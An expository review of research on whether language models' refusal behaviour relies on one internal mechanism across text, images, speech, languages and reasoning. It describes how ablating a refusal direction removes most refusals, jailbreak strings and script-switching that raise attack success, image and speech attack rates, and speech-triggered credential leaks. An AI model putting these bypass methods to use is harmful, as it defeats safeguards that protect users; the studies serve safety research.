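# Whether Safety Behaviours Share One Internal Mechanism Across Text, Images, Speech and Reasoning

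## Background: model designs and what sharing a mechanism means

A language model refuses when it declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with identity theft, and to answer ordinary ones. Most of this training has used text, but many models now also take images, video or speech as input, and many write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It is an open question whether these extended models still refuse through the text model's internal mechanism or through a new one.

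If refusal is one mechanism, a developer's fix in text also protects every other kind of input, but an attacker who finds a flaw in text can exploit it in the others too. If refusal is several mechanisms, each needs its own training and tests. That would be expensive, because harmful examples that combine pictures and words are harder to collect than harmful sentences. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), this is why models with image input get little safety training of their own and mostly inherit their safety from the text model inside them.

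Researchers can study a model's internals only if they can download its parameters, so nearly all the internal evidence comes from such open-weight models, most with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusal rather than other safety behaviours. It is uncertain whether it applies to the largest closed models.

### How images enter a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A vision-language model, which also takes images, has three main parts. The image encoder is a neural network that cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. The projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors. The backbone is the language model itself, which processes image tokens and word tokens in one sequence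 and writes the answer. Models that take speech can use the same design with an audio encoder.

Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a typical case. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team joined an existing encoder, SigLIP-2, to its text model Qwen3 through a projector that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one token. The team first trained only the projector, on 67 billion tokens, and then trained the encoder, projector and backbone together on roughly two trillion more tokens of mixed data. This second stage could change every weight in the backbone, so the finished backbone is no longer the original text model. The team later trained the backbone on text alone, using the outputs of a stronger model, and reasoning improved on image tasks too. Reasoning skill evidently transfers from text to images, though refusal may not transfer the same way.

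Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained only a projector of 50 million parameters between a frozen encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen text model with 743 billion parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with pictures, the combined system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. If such a system refuses a harmful picture, it does so using text-model weights that were never trained on pictures. Those weights might still process pictures differently from sentences. Lee and colleagues compared the average image token with the average text token by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.02 where the tokens enter the model, 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. They did not study refusal, but a mechanism that relies on the early layers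 would receive image tokens that are still quite different from text tokens.

Both of these are adapted models, in which developers train the text model first and add images afterwards. A natively multimodal model learns from text and images together from the start. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call these approaches late fusion and early fusion, and compare them in models of up to 3.5 billion parameters. With the same amount of data, early fusion better preserved performance on text, while late fusion gave better performance on images, though its advantage shrank as models grew. Developers have been moving towards early fusion, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as examples. An adapted model may have kept the way of refusing that it had as a text-only model. Since a native model was never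 text-only, researchers can only ask whether it came to use the same parts for refusal in text and images.

Researchers disagree about which multimodal models are "native". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, use the word to refer to training history, as this report does. The ten vision-language models they examined include Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, which they classed as adapted, and Qwen3.5, GLM-4.1V-Thinking and Gemma 4, which they classed as native. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, go by how deeply image features enter the backbone, and so count Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 as native. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), which Li and colleagues cite for the term, treats early and late fusion as two architectures and found that their performance converges at larger sizes. Adapted and native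 models can also have similar components. Qwen3.5 keeps an image front end similar to that of Qwen3-VL, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026). A result that holds for "adapted and native models" may therefore cover less variety than the phrase suggests.

### How models learn to reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. An ordinary chat model answers the prompt directly, so whatever determines whether it refuses has to happen before the first word of the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that in a reasoning model this could happen at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the trace, or at the step from trace to answer. Where it happens may depend largely on how the model learned to reason.

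One route is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A first version, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. Fixed rules scored each attempt for a correct final answer and the required format, and training then favoured attempts that scored above their group's average. The reward did not take into account safety or the content of the reasoning. For the full R1, DeepSeek added a later stage that also used a safety reward model, a separate network trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, which scored both the reasoning trace and the answer. DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

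Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, takes less compute than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used it to fine-tune smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated by R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no safety-specific training is documented for these distilled models. Their refusals must then come from the original small models, from patterns in R1's samples, or from both.

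In deliberative alignment, developers teach the model to reason over a written safety policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy text in front of each prompt, collect traces and answers that refer to it, and then delete the policy text from the data.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns both the policy and how to apply it.
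4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

Earlier methods used such a policy only to produce training labels and never gave the model the text. This route is a plausible candidate for building a new refusal mechanism, since the refusals are supposed to follow from the reasoning. The open model GPT-OSS-20B was trained this way. The routes overlap in practice. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a version in which a stronger model writes the policy-based traces and a weaker one imitates them, so a single model can be both distilled and deliberatively aligned.

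### Directions, addition and ablation

The backbone is a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector for each token, called its hidden state. The layer adds to that vector information from other tokens (through attention) and the output of a small network that processes the token by itself (an MLP). Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

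Researchers look for refusal in these vectors by comparing averages:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

Suppose the average hidden state is (4, 5) on requests that the model refuses and (1, 1) on requests that it answers. The refusal direction r is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

The methods for computing the direction differ slightly. D'Incà and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and use only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction controls refusal in 13 text models, which prompted much of this work. They sorted 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions by their content, computed a candidate direction for every layer and for several token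 positions, and kept the one that best switched refusal on and off with little other effect. The two ways of sorting give almost the same groups when a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, but the groups differ when it answers many of them, as can happen with images.

Once a direction is in hand, there are two basic things to do with it. The first is to add it while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·r

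Steering adds a multiple of the refusal direction r to a hidden state h, giving h + ar, where a sets the strength. If h = (5, 0) and r = (3, 4), the unit vector along r is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h on the refusal direction, the amount of h that points that way, is h·r̂ = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Adding r once (a = 1) gives (8, 4) and raises the projection to 8. A negative a lowers it.

The second is ablation, which removes the direction altogether:

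h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

For the same h, ablation removes 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). The projection of the result on r̂ is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, and the component at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. In practice, addition and ablation are less symmetrical than their formulas suggest, because Arditi and colleagues added the direction at a single layer but ablated it at every layer so that later layers could not reintroduce it.

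### Three stages and three possible answers

"The refusal mechanism" can mean several things, and some apparent disagreements come from this ambiguity. Refusal can be split into three stages. First, the model recognises harm by forming an internal representation that the request is harmful. It then decides whether to refuse, which depends on how strong that representation must be to trigger a refusal. Finally, it produces the words of the refusal. "Recognise" and "decide" refer here to computations and don't imply awareness.

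Experiments on text models support the distinction between the first two stages. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a separate direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together. The distinction between deciding and producing is more a matter of convenience, and many experiments cannot detect it. Arditi and colleagues, for example, counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which measures the last stage and leaves the earlier two to be inferred.

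Each stage could be common to all inputs or particular to one, which leaves three main candidates for an answer:

| Candidate | Recognising harm | Deciding to refuse | What a fix made in text would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism throughout | Shared | Shared | Every input, whichever stage it repairs |
| Shared decision, different recognition | Separate | Shared | Every input if it repairs the decision; text alone if it repairs recognition |
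| Separate mechanisms | Separate | Separate | Text alone |

Under the middle candidate, a model with a sound refusal mechanism could still describe how to carry out a crime shown in a photograph, because it never represented the harm in the picture in a form that the decision stage could use. Lowering the refusal threshold would help only to a limited extent, since it cannot make up for a missing signal, and the model would refuse more harmless requests.

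The same possibilities apply to reasoning models, with the reasoning trace in place of the image. The trace might provide a new way of recognising harm that feeds into an existing decision stage, or the model might make the decision in the trace itself. The answer may differ between images and reasoning.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the model is about to refuse. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues warn that a probe trained on harmful and safe content may just learn to detect weapons. They sorted their examples by how the model responded, and even then used the probe only to narrow down the candidates for a causal test.

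Steering shows that adding a direction is sufficient to cause a behaviour. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga and called the information potentially harmful. Steering does not show whether the model uses that direction without intervention, which matters a good deal for images. If adding a direction taken from text makes a model refuse harmful pictures, the backbone still responds to the text signal while it processes a picture. But the picture may not produce that signal by itself, and if it did so reliably, there would be less need to add it.

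Ablation shows that a part of a model is necessary for refusal if removing the part makes refusals disappear. But a damaged model may refuse less because it does everything worse, so a careful study also measures general ability. Models can also self-repair, meaning that when one neuron (a single internal unit) is switched off, others compensate. An ablation that changes nothing is then weak evidence that the part did nothing. Li and colleagues dealt with this by searching three times, each time with the neurons found in earlier rounds switched off. They set each neuron to its average value on safe requests rather than to zero, which may be an abnormal value for the network. Using the average is a form of patching, which means replacing an internal value with the value from another input. As a check, they did the same to 300 control neurons to measure how much disturbing an arbitrary neuron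 changes refusal.

Behaviour alone does not show that a mechanism is sufficient or necessary. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests when they are typed and 60% of the same requests when they are shown as pictures. A shared decision stage could produce this gap if the model recognises harmful content less reliably in pictures, but so could a separate, weaker mechanism for images. Equal rates would also be inconclusive, because two separate mechanisms can have the same success rate.

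To test for sharing, researchers have to find a mechanism using one kind of input and measure its effect on another. For example, they can use text to find a part of the model involved in refusal, remove it, and count how often the model still refuses harmful images. If refusals of both text and images fall sharply while general ability holds up, image refusal depends on a part that text refusal also uses. If only text refusals fall, the model has another way to refuse images, though this may be a backup that was inactive before the removal. Researchers also need to run the reverse experiment, starting with a part found using images, because images could have an additional mechanism of their own even if the text mechanism serves both.

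## Experiments on text models

Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction, which is the simplest account of how text models refuse. Researchers later found more directions, which complicate any comparison between text and images.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. To choose among the many candidate directions in each model, they needed a quick way to compare them. They relied on the fact that a model's refusals usually begin with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the probability that the reply starts with one of these tokens, the refusal score is

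score = log(P / (1 − P))

The score is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. A candidate qualified only if adding it pushed the average score on harmless requests above zero and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on those requests. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, since an ablation close to the output might simply stop the model from writing "I". Of the candidates that passed, they kept the one whose ablation lowered the score on harmful requests the most. The chosen candidate came from layer 21 of 80 in the largest Llama 2 model and layer 62 of 80 in the largest Qwen model.

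Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction removed most of these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers also built the ablation into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and tested the edited models on 159 other harmful requests. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, was 78% to 84% in three Qwen models and 61% to 80% in three Llama 2 models. The Llama 2 rates were only 4% to 23% with the default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that included safety guidelines. So something besides the direction can still prevent most harmful answers in Llama 2.

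The ablation did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

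Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say it is unclear what the direction represents. It might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Token positions help separate these meanings. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which places a few fixed tokens between the request and the reply to mark the start of the assistant's turn. A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the last token of the request is the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole request.

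*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found its harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and its refusal direction at the template tokens. According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), it also gives causal evidence that the two can diverge under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues took all their candidate directions from template tokens, so the direction they chose probably relates more to the decision to refuse than to recognising harm.

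One of Arditi and colleagues' own experiments fits this reading. They added a string of apparent nonsense after harmful requests, which made a small Qwen model comply. The refusal direction was then about as weak as it is for harmless requests. The attention heads (units that copy information between tokens) that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the harmful request to the string. An earlier study by Zou and colleagues found that such strings left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. The two findings are compatible if harm and refusal have separate representations, as Zou and colleagues held, although Arditi and colleagues present them as contrasting. The Qwen experiment covered only one model and one string.

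### Many directions that control refusal

Averaging hidden states produces one direction per layer and position, so it can't show how many other directions would work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by optimisation. They repeatedly adjusted a random vector so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the resulting directions worked about as well as the averaged one for ablation, and better on average for subtraction.

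They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. The coefficients cannot be negative because a reversed direction would work against refusal. The researchers drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal in every model they tested. In the Qwen2.5 family, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and they did so faster in the smaller models.

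This doesn't yet mean that a model has five refusal mechanisms, because two directions at right angles might feed into the same computation. Wollschläger and colleagues found evidence of this. When they trained a direction at right angles to the averaged one, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Removing a vector doesn't change the component along a perpendicular one at the same layer, so the network's later computations must have connected the two directions.

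They therefore adopted a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several independent refusal directions, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, ablating four or more of these directions together removed more refusals than ablating the averaged direction. Text refusal is thus not entirely a single mechanism. It is uncertain how much a model uses these extra directions by itself, since the search selects for directions that work under intervention. The researchers showed that a string of added text could suppress one of them, and the same string jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But they had also optimised the string to produce compliant answers, so its success may not come only from suppressing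 that direction.

### Why different directions can have the same effect

Refusal directions from different kinds of input can have a low cosine similarity, which researchers often use to compare them, and still act through the same mechanism. Suppose refusal depends only on a single weighted sum of the hidden state that later layers compute, w·h, with w = (1, 1). Adding r₁ = (1, 0) to h raises the sum by 1, and so does adding r₂ = (0, 1). The two directions therefore affect refusal equally and through the same mechanism, although their cosine similarity is 0. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so many more directions can be orthogonal to each other and still raise the same sum.

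Low similarity can also come from the way researchers compute the directions. An average over refused requests contains whatever those requests have in common, including their subject and style. Write two directions as

r₁ = s + t₁ and r₂ = s + t₂

where s is a shared refusal component and t₁ and t₂ reflect the two sets of prompts. If all three are at right angles, s has length 1 and each t has length 2, the cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Steering with either direction still adds all of s.

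Ablation behaves differently in this example. Take a hidden state h = s + t₂ from the second kind of request and ablate r₁. The result is

h′ = h − (1/5)(s + t₁) = (4/5)s + t₂ − (1/5)t₁

Four fifths of the shared refusal component remains after ablation. A direction can therefore transfer well under steering and poorly under ablation even when there is only one mechanism. If ablating a text direction doesn't stop the model from refusing harmful images, the direction may have been too impure, with too much in it besides the shared component.

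High similarity between two directions isn't conclusive evidence of a shared mechanism either, because they can be similar for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as a shared topic. Similar behaviour under strong steering is also inconclusive, since two separate mechanisms could both produce "I can't help with that".

### Refusing for different reasons

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found directions that differ but have similar effects. They computed directions for 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were incomplete, that the model could not carry out, or that treated it as a person. One covered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

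In the Gemma model, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the direction for general safety refusals had a similarity of only 0.13 to the one for incomplete requests. Sampling noise doesn't explain such differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category usually had similarities above 0.95.

The researchers then steered the models with each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. When asked about stealing money from an old lady, the model steered with one direction replied that it was not a person, and with another it replied that it could not understand the question.

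The paper's description of this as a single control knob is too strong. When a model refuses nearly every prompt, refusal rates cannot differ much between directions. At 60% of full strength, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 47% with the incomplete-request direction, no higher than without steering, to 100% with several of the safety directions. In Qwen, the incomplete-request direction barely changed the refusal rate at the strength reported.

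The ablation results were harder to interpret. On Gemma, no direction from a single category reversed more than about 14% of refusals in a pool drawn from all 11 categories. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence that individual directions transfer poorly. But two of the directions, including the incomplete-request direction, reversed none of the 227 refusals, so they evidently failed even on their own category and can't be used to test transfer. The results also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Two directions computed from different selections of WildGuardMix reversed 2% and 76% of Gemma's refusals.

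According to the paper's main results, a direction mixed from all 11 categories also reverses 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In the appendix, however, those figures belong to other ways of choosing prompts, and the averages for the mixed direction are 35% to 46%. The evidence for a common core is therefore weaker than the main text suggests, but some remains. After the researchers ablated a safety direction that did work, Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the requests it had previously refused in the safety and over-refusal categories, compared with 34% to 45% in the other four. Safety refusals and other refusals seem to overlap only partly.

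Part of the geometric difference probably comes from the prompts, since an incomplete request is very different from a request for help with a crime. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this more tightly by building 213 sets of four prompts with matched topics and wording. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model could not know, such as the phone number of a fictional person, and another asked for something it should not provide. The other two were answerable versions of these. They tested three chat models, plus a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

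After subtracting the answerable versions, the paper compares the direction for "I do not know" refusals with the one for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 in all six models. The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line midway between them. This adds no evidence, because for unit vectors with cosine similarity c the projection is always √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even for directions at right angles.

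Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than in the other direction. Those trained to tell safety refusals from their answerable versions were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, whereas those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Another possibility is that the knowledge probes learned a shortcut, such as recognising made-up names. They were about 95% accurate on their own task, so there was little pressure to learn anything more general. Either way, these results show what classifiers can read from the hidden states and are only weak evidence about what causes a refusal.

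The steering results are more direct. Adding either direction generally increased refusals of both kinds of answerable prompt, strongly in the further-trained Llama model and only slightly in the Gemma one. The parts of the directions specific to each type of refusal changed the stated reason in the examples shown, and they separated mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues propose that the model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. If so, the recognition of missing knowledge and the recognition of harm, though quite different, feed into a largely shared decision. The middle candidate in the background section is the same arrangement for text and images.

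### The same request in other languages

Translation is closer to the case of images, because it changes the form of a request while keeping its meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and computed refusal directions in several of them. Ablating the English direction made models from four families answer many more harmful requests in every language. In three models, ablating a German, Chinese or Thai direction also raised the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more in the other languages where the models had previously refused reliably. Showing that a mechanism is shared requires this kind of two-way test, and the results are strong evidence for a common decision stage across languages.

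The models were nevertheless much less safe in some languages. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, before any intervention. The last column gives the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests separate into two groups. The maximum score is 1.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
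| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models separate harmful from harmless requests less well outside English, and that this weakens the signal for refusal. Their separation score supports this only in part, since it is higher for Yoruba than for German although the model is far less safe in Yoruba. Their intervention is better evidence. They computed the average difference in hidden states between harmful requests the model failed to refuse and those it refused. Subtracting this difference from the hidden states of the first group made the model refuse nearly all of them, so it could still refuse these requests when given a sufficient signal. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 reduced the share of harmful requests it answered to zero in most languages,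 but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Ifebi and colleagues looked at where the signal is lost, using 385 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, in 18 languages. In Llama 3.1, the average attack success rate rose from about 8% in widely used languages to more than 70% in those with less training data. Yet probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts well in all but the languages with the least training data. These included some languages in which the model often complied, so the information was present but did not trigger a refusal. Because the researchers trained a separate probe for each language, the results don't show that the model encodes harm in the same way in each. The probes may also have relied on particular words, since each harmful prompt differed from its harmless counterpart only in the phrases that made it harmful.

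They also tried writing translated requests in a different alphabet. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, failed to refuse 14% of harmful requests written in Korean script and 98% when the same Korean was written in Latin letters. Some of these replies may have been confused and harmless, because the researchers counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack.

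### How far the comparison with images goes

Translated text, even in the wrong alphabet, enters the model through its ordinary vocabulary. During its original training, the model learned a vector for each token while its later layers learned to process those vectors. Image tokens have no entries in the vocabulary, and the backbone of an adapted model receives them only after it has learned to process text. In GLM-5.2, image tokens became similar to text tokens, on average, only in the later layers. A result that holds across languages may therefore not hold for images.

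Pictures can also split a request across two inputs, whereas a translation keeps the whole request in one place. For example, a user can show a picture of a weapon and type only "How do I make this?" The model has to combine the picture and the text to recognise the harm, because each is harmless or incomplete by itself.

The comparison is stronger for the decision to refuse. After a request that includes an image, the model still processes the same text template tokens before it replies, and Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction at these tokens. An adapted model could keep its text-based decision stage but receive a weaker or differently encoded signal of harm from the picture, much as seems to happen with Yoruba. In that case, adding a text direction should restore refusal on harmful images. Experiments with images and speech have tested this prediction. The cosine similarity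 between text and image directions would be a much poorer test, because directions for different refusals within text range from nearly identical to almost perpendicular.

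## The same request as text, image and speech

A direct way to compare inputs is to give a model the same harmful request in several forms and count how often it refuses. Such tests need no access to a model's internals, so they can include closed models. But changing a request's form usually changes other things too, such as how precisely it states what the user wants.

### Attack success by input form

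Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, studied three open models that accept text, images and speech. Before modifying the models, they measured attack success on 500 harmful requests from a benchmark called Omni-SafetyBench:

| Model | Text | Text and image | Text and speech | Text, image and speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.8% | 51.2% | 23.2% | 40.0% |
| VITA-1.5 | 10.0% | 46.0% | 22.0% | 32.6% |
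| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 10.4% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 69.4% |

All three models gave many more harmful answers when part of the request was in a picture. Adding speech to the picture made MiniCPM-o less safe but the other two safer, so the risk doesn't always grow with each added type of input.

The text, image and speech versions of a request differ in more than format. In the image version, the harmful key phrase is taken out of the typed text and written in a picture that also contains an AI-generated scene. The speech version has background noise. Misunderstanding could also distort the rates, since a model that cannot make out a request is unlikely to give a useful harmful answer and will look safer than it is.

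Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, corrected for this in their own tests of the benchmark. They asked each model a separate, harmless question about what the input contained, and five language models judged whether the description was right. They then calculated

conditional attack success = harmful answers to understood inputs / understood inputs

The conditional rate is the share of harmful answers among the inputs a model understands. If a model understands 60 of 100 inputs and gives harmful answers to 30 of those, its ordinary rate is 30% and its conditional rate is 50%. For MiniCPM-o, the conditional rate was 15.6% for text, 62.3% for text with a picture of the written phrase, and 49.8% for text with noise-free speech, so noise and misreading don't explain the gap in this model. The model could still be failing to recognise harm, because a model may describe a picture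 correctly when asked but not represent it as harmful while answering a different question.

The gap varies a lot even among closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's conditional rate averaged 7.3% on single inputs and 11.3% on combinations of text, speech and pictures or video. For the newer Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 6.8% and 27.5%.

### Speech with the same words

Speech allows a cleaner comparison with text than pictures do, because reading a request aloud keeps every word. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave models matched requests as text and as speech, and found that speech did little to reduce refusals of openly harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clean speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports small differences for two other models. Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers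 to speech, and Qwen2 to text.

Other safety behaviours did not carry over as well. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers, which a careful model should decline. Gemini 3 Pro leaked the credential in 23.9% of the text cases and 77.7% of the clean speech cases. Switching from text to speech made the model safer in one respect and much less safe in another, so a result about refusing harmful requests may not apply to privacy. Such leaks are unlikely to come from a failure to notice the credentials, because Gemini 3 Flash detected them in 98.0% of English speech inputs but leaked them in 88.8% when asked to handle the same inputs.

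A voice can also carry information that the words don't. In one test, a child asks how to do something that is safe only for an adult, such as using a power drill. GPT-4o's audio version answered every request directly, and Gemini 3 Pro took account of the child's voice in only 39.5% of cases. When the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" after the request, the best of three text models responded appropriately in 92.5% of cases. The speech and text results come from different models, but the leading speech models could usually identify the cue when asked about it. They had the information, but it often didn't affect their answers, as Ifebi and colleagues found for harmful requests in some languages.

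Developers of frontier models could publish matched comparisons of this kind, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does not include one. It has separate tests for text and for combined text and images, and no section on speech. For the largest model in the family, 98.2% of answers to text prompts about hate were acceptable, compared with 99.9% for prompts with images. For self-harm, the figures were 94.5% and 98.9%. These differences do not show that the model is safer with images, because OpenAI built the text test from cases that earlier models had handled badly. The scores also measure whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policies, not whether the model refused.

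### Separating the question from the picture

When both the typed query and the image are harmful, a refusal could be a response to either. To separate the two, Li and colleagues tested ten vision-language models on 472 harmful requests, combining three kinds of typed query with eight image conditions. The query was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown in the image. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene, and the harmful request written out in three styles. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

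The table gives refusal rates for six of the ten models. "Scene" means a picture of a harmful scene, and "written" means an image of the harmful request in plain lettering.

| Model | Harmful query, no image | Harmful query, scene | Harmless query, scene | Neutral query, scene | Neutral query, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
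| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Five of the ten models refused harmful queries more than 90% of the time, whatever the image. Nine of the ten refused harmless queries less than 26% of the time, even when the image showed a harmful scene. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the typed text. They think images trigger refusal to the extent that the model can read words in them, since all ten models refused the neutral query more often when the image contained a written request than when it showed a scene.

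The two kinds of image in that last comparison also carry different amounts of information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words. A written request makes it clear exactly what the user wants, but a scene may show only a person at a computer, and listing the steps of that activity could be harmless. Some of the 31-point gap for InternVL3.5-8B may therefore come from vague pictures rather than from a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests shown as scenes.

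The model gets about the same information in the first and last columns, since the full request moves from the typed text into the picture. In seven of the ten models, the refusal rate changed by no more than 5 points between the two. In the other three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-2B and GLM-4.1V, it fell by 12 to 18 points. Most of these models can evidently refuse a request in an image nearly as reliably as a typed one. This is consistent with a shared decision stage, but safety training on images of text could also have produced it.

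*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025), a test of over-refusal, shows more clearly that written words in an image can affect whether a model refuses, even when the typed request is harmless. It asked 18 models to describe images containing harmful or harmless written instructions. With the same typed request, GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful images and 0.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the harmful images, which isn't necessarily a safety failure, since describing an image is a different task from following the instruction in it.

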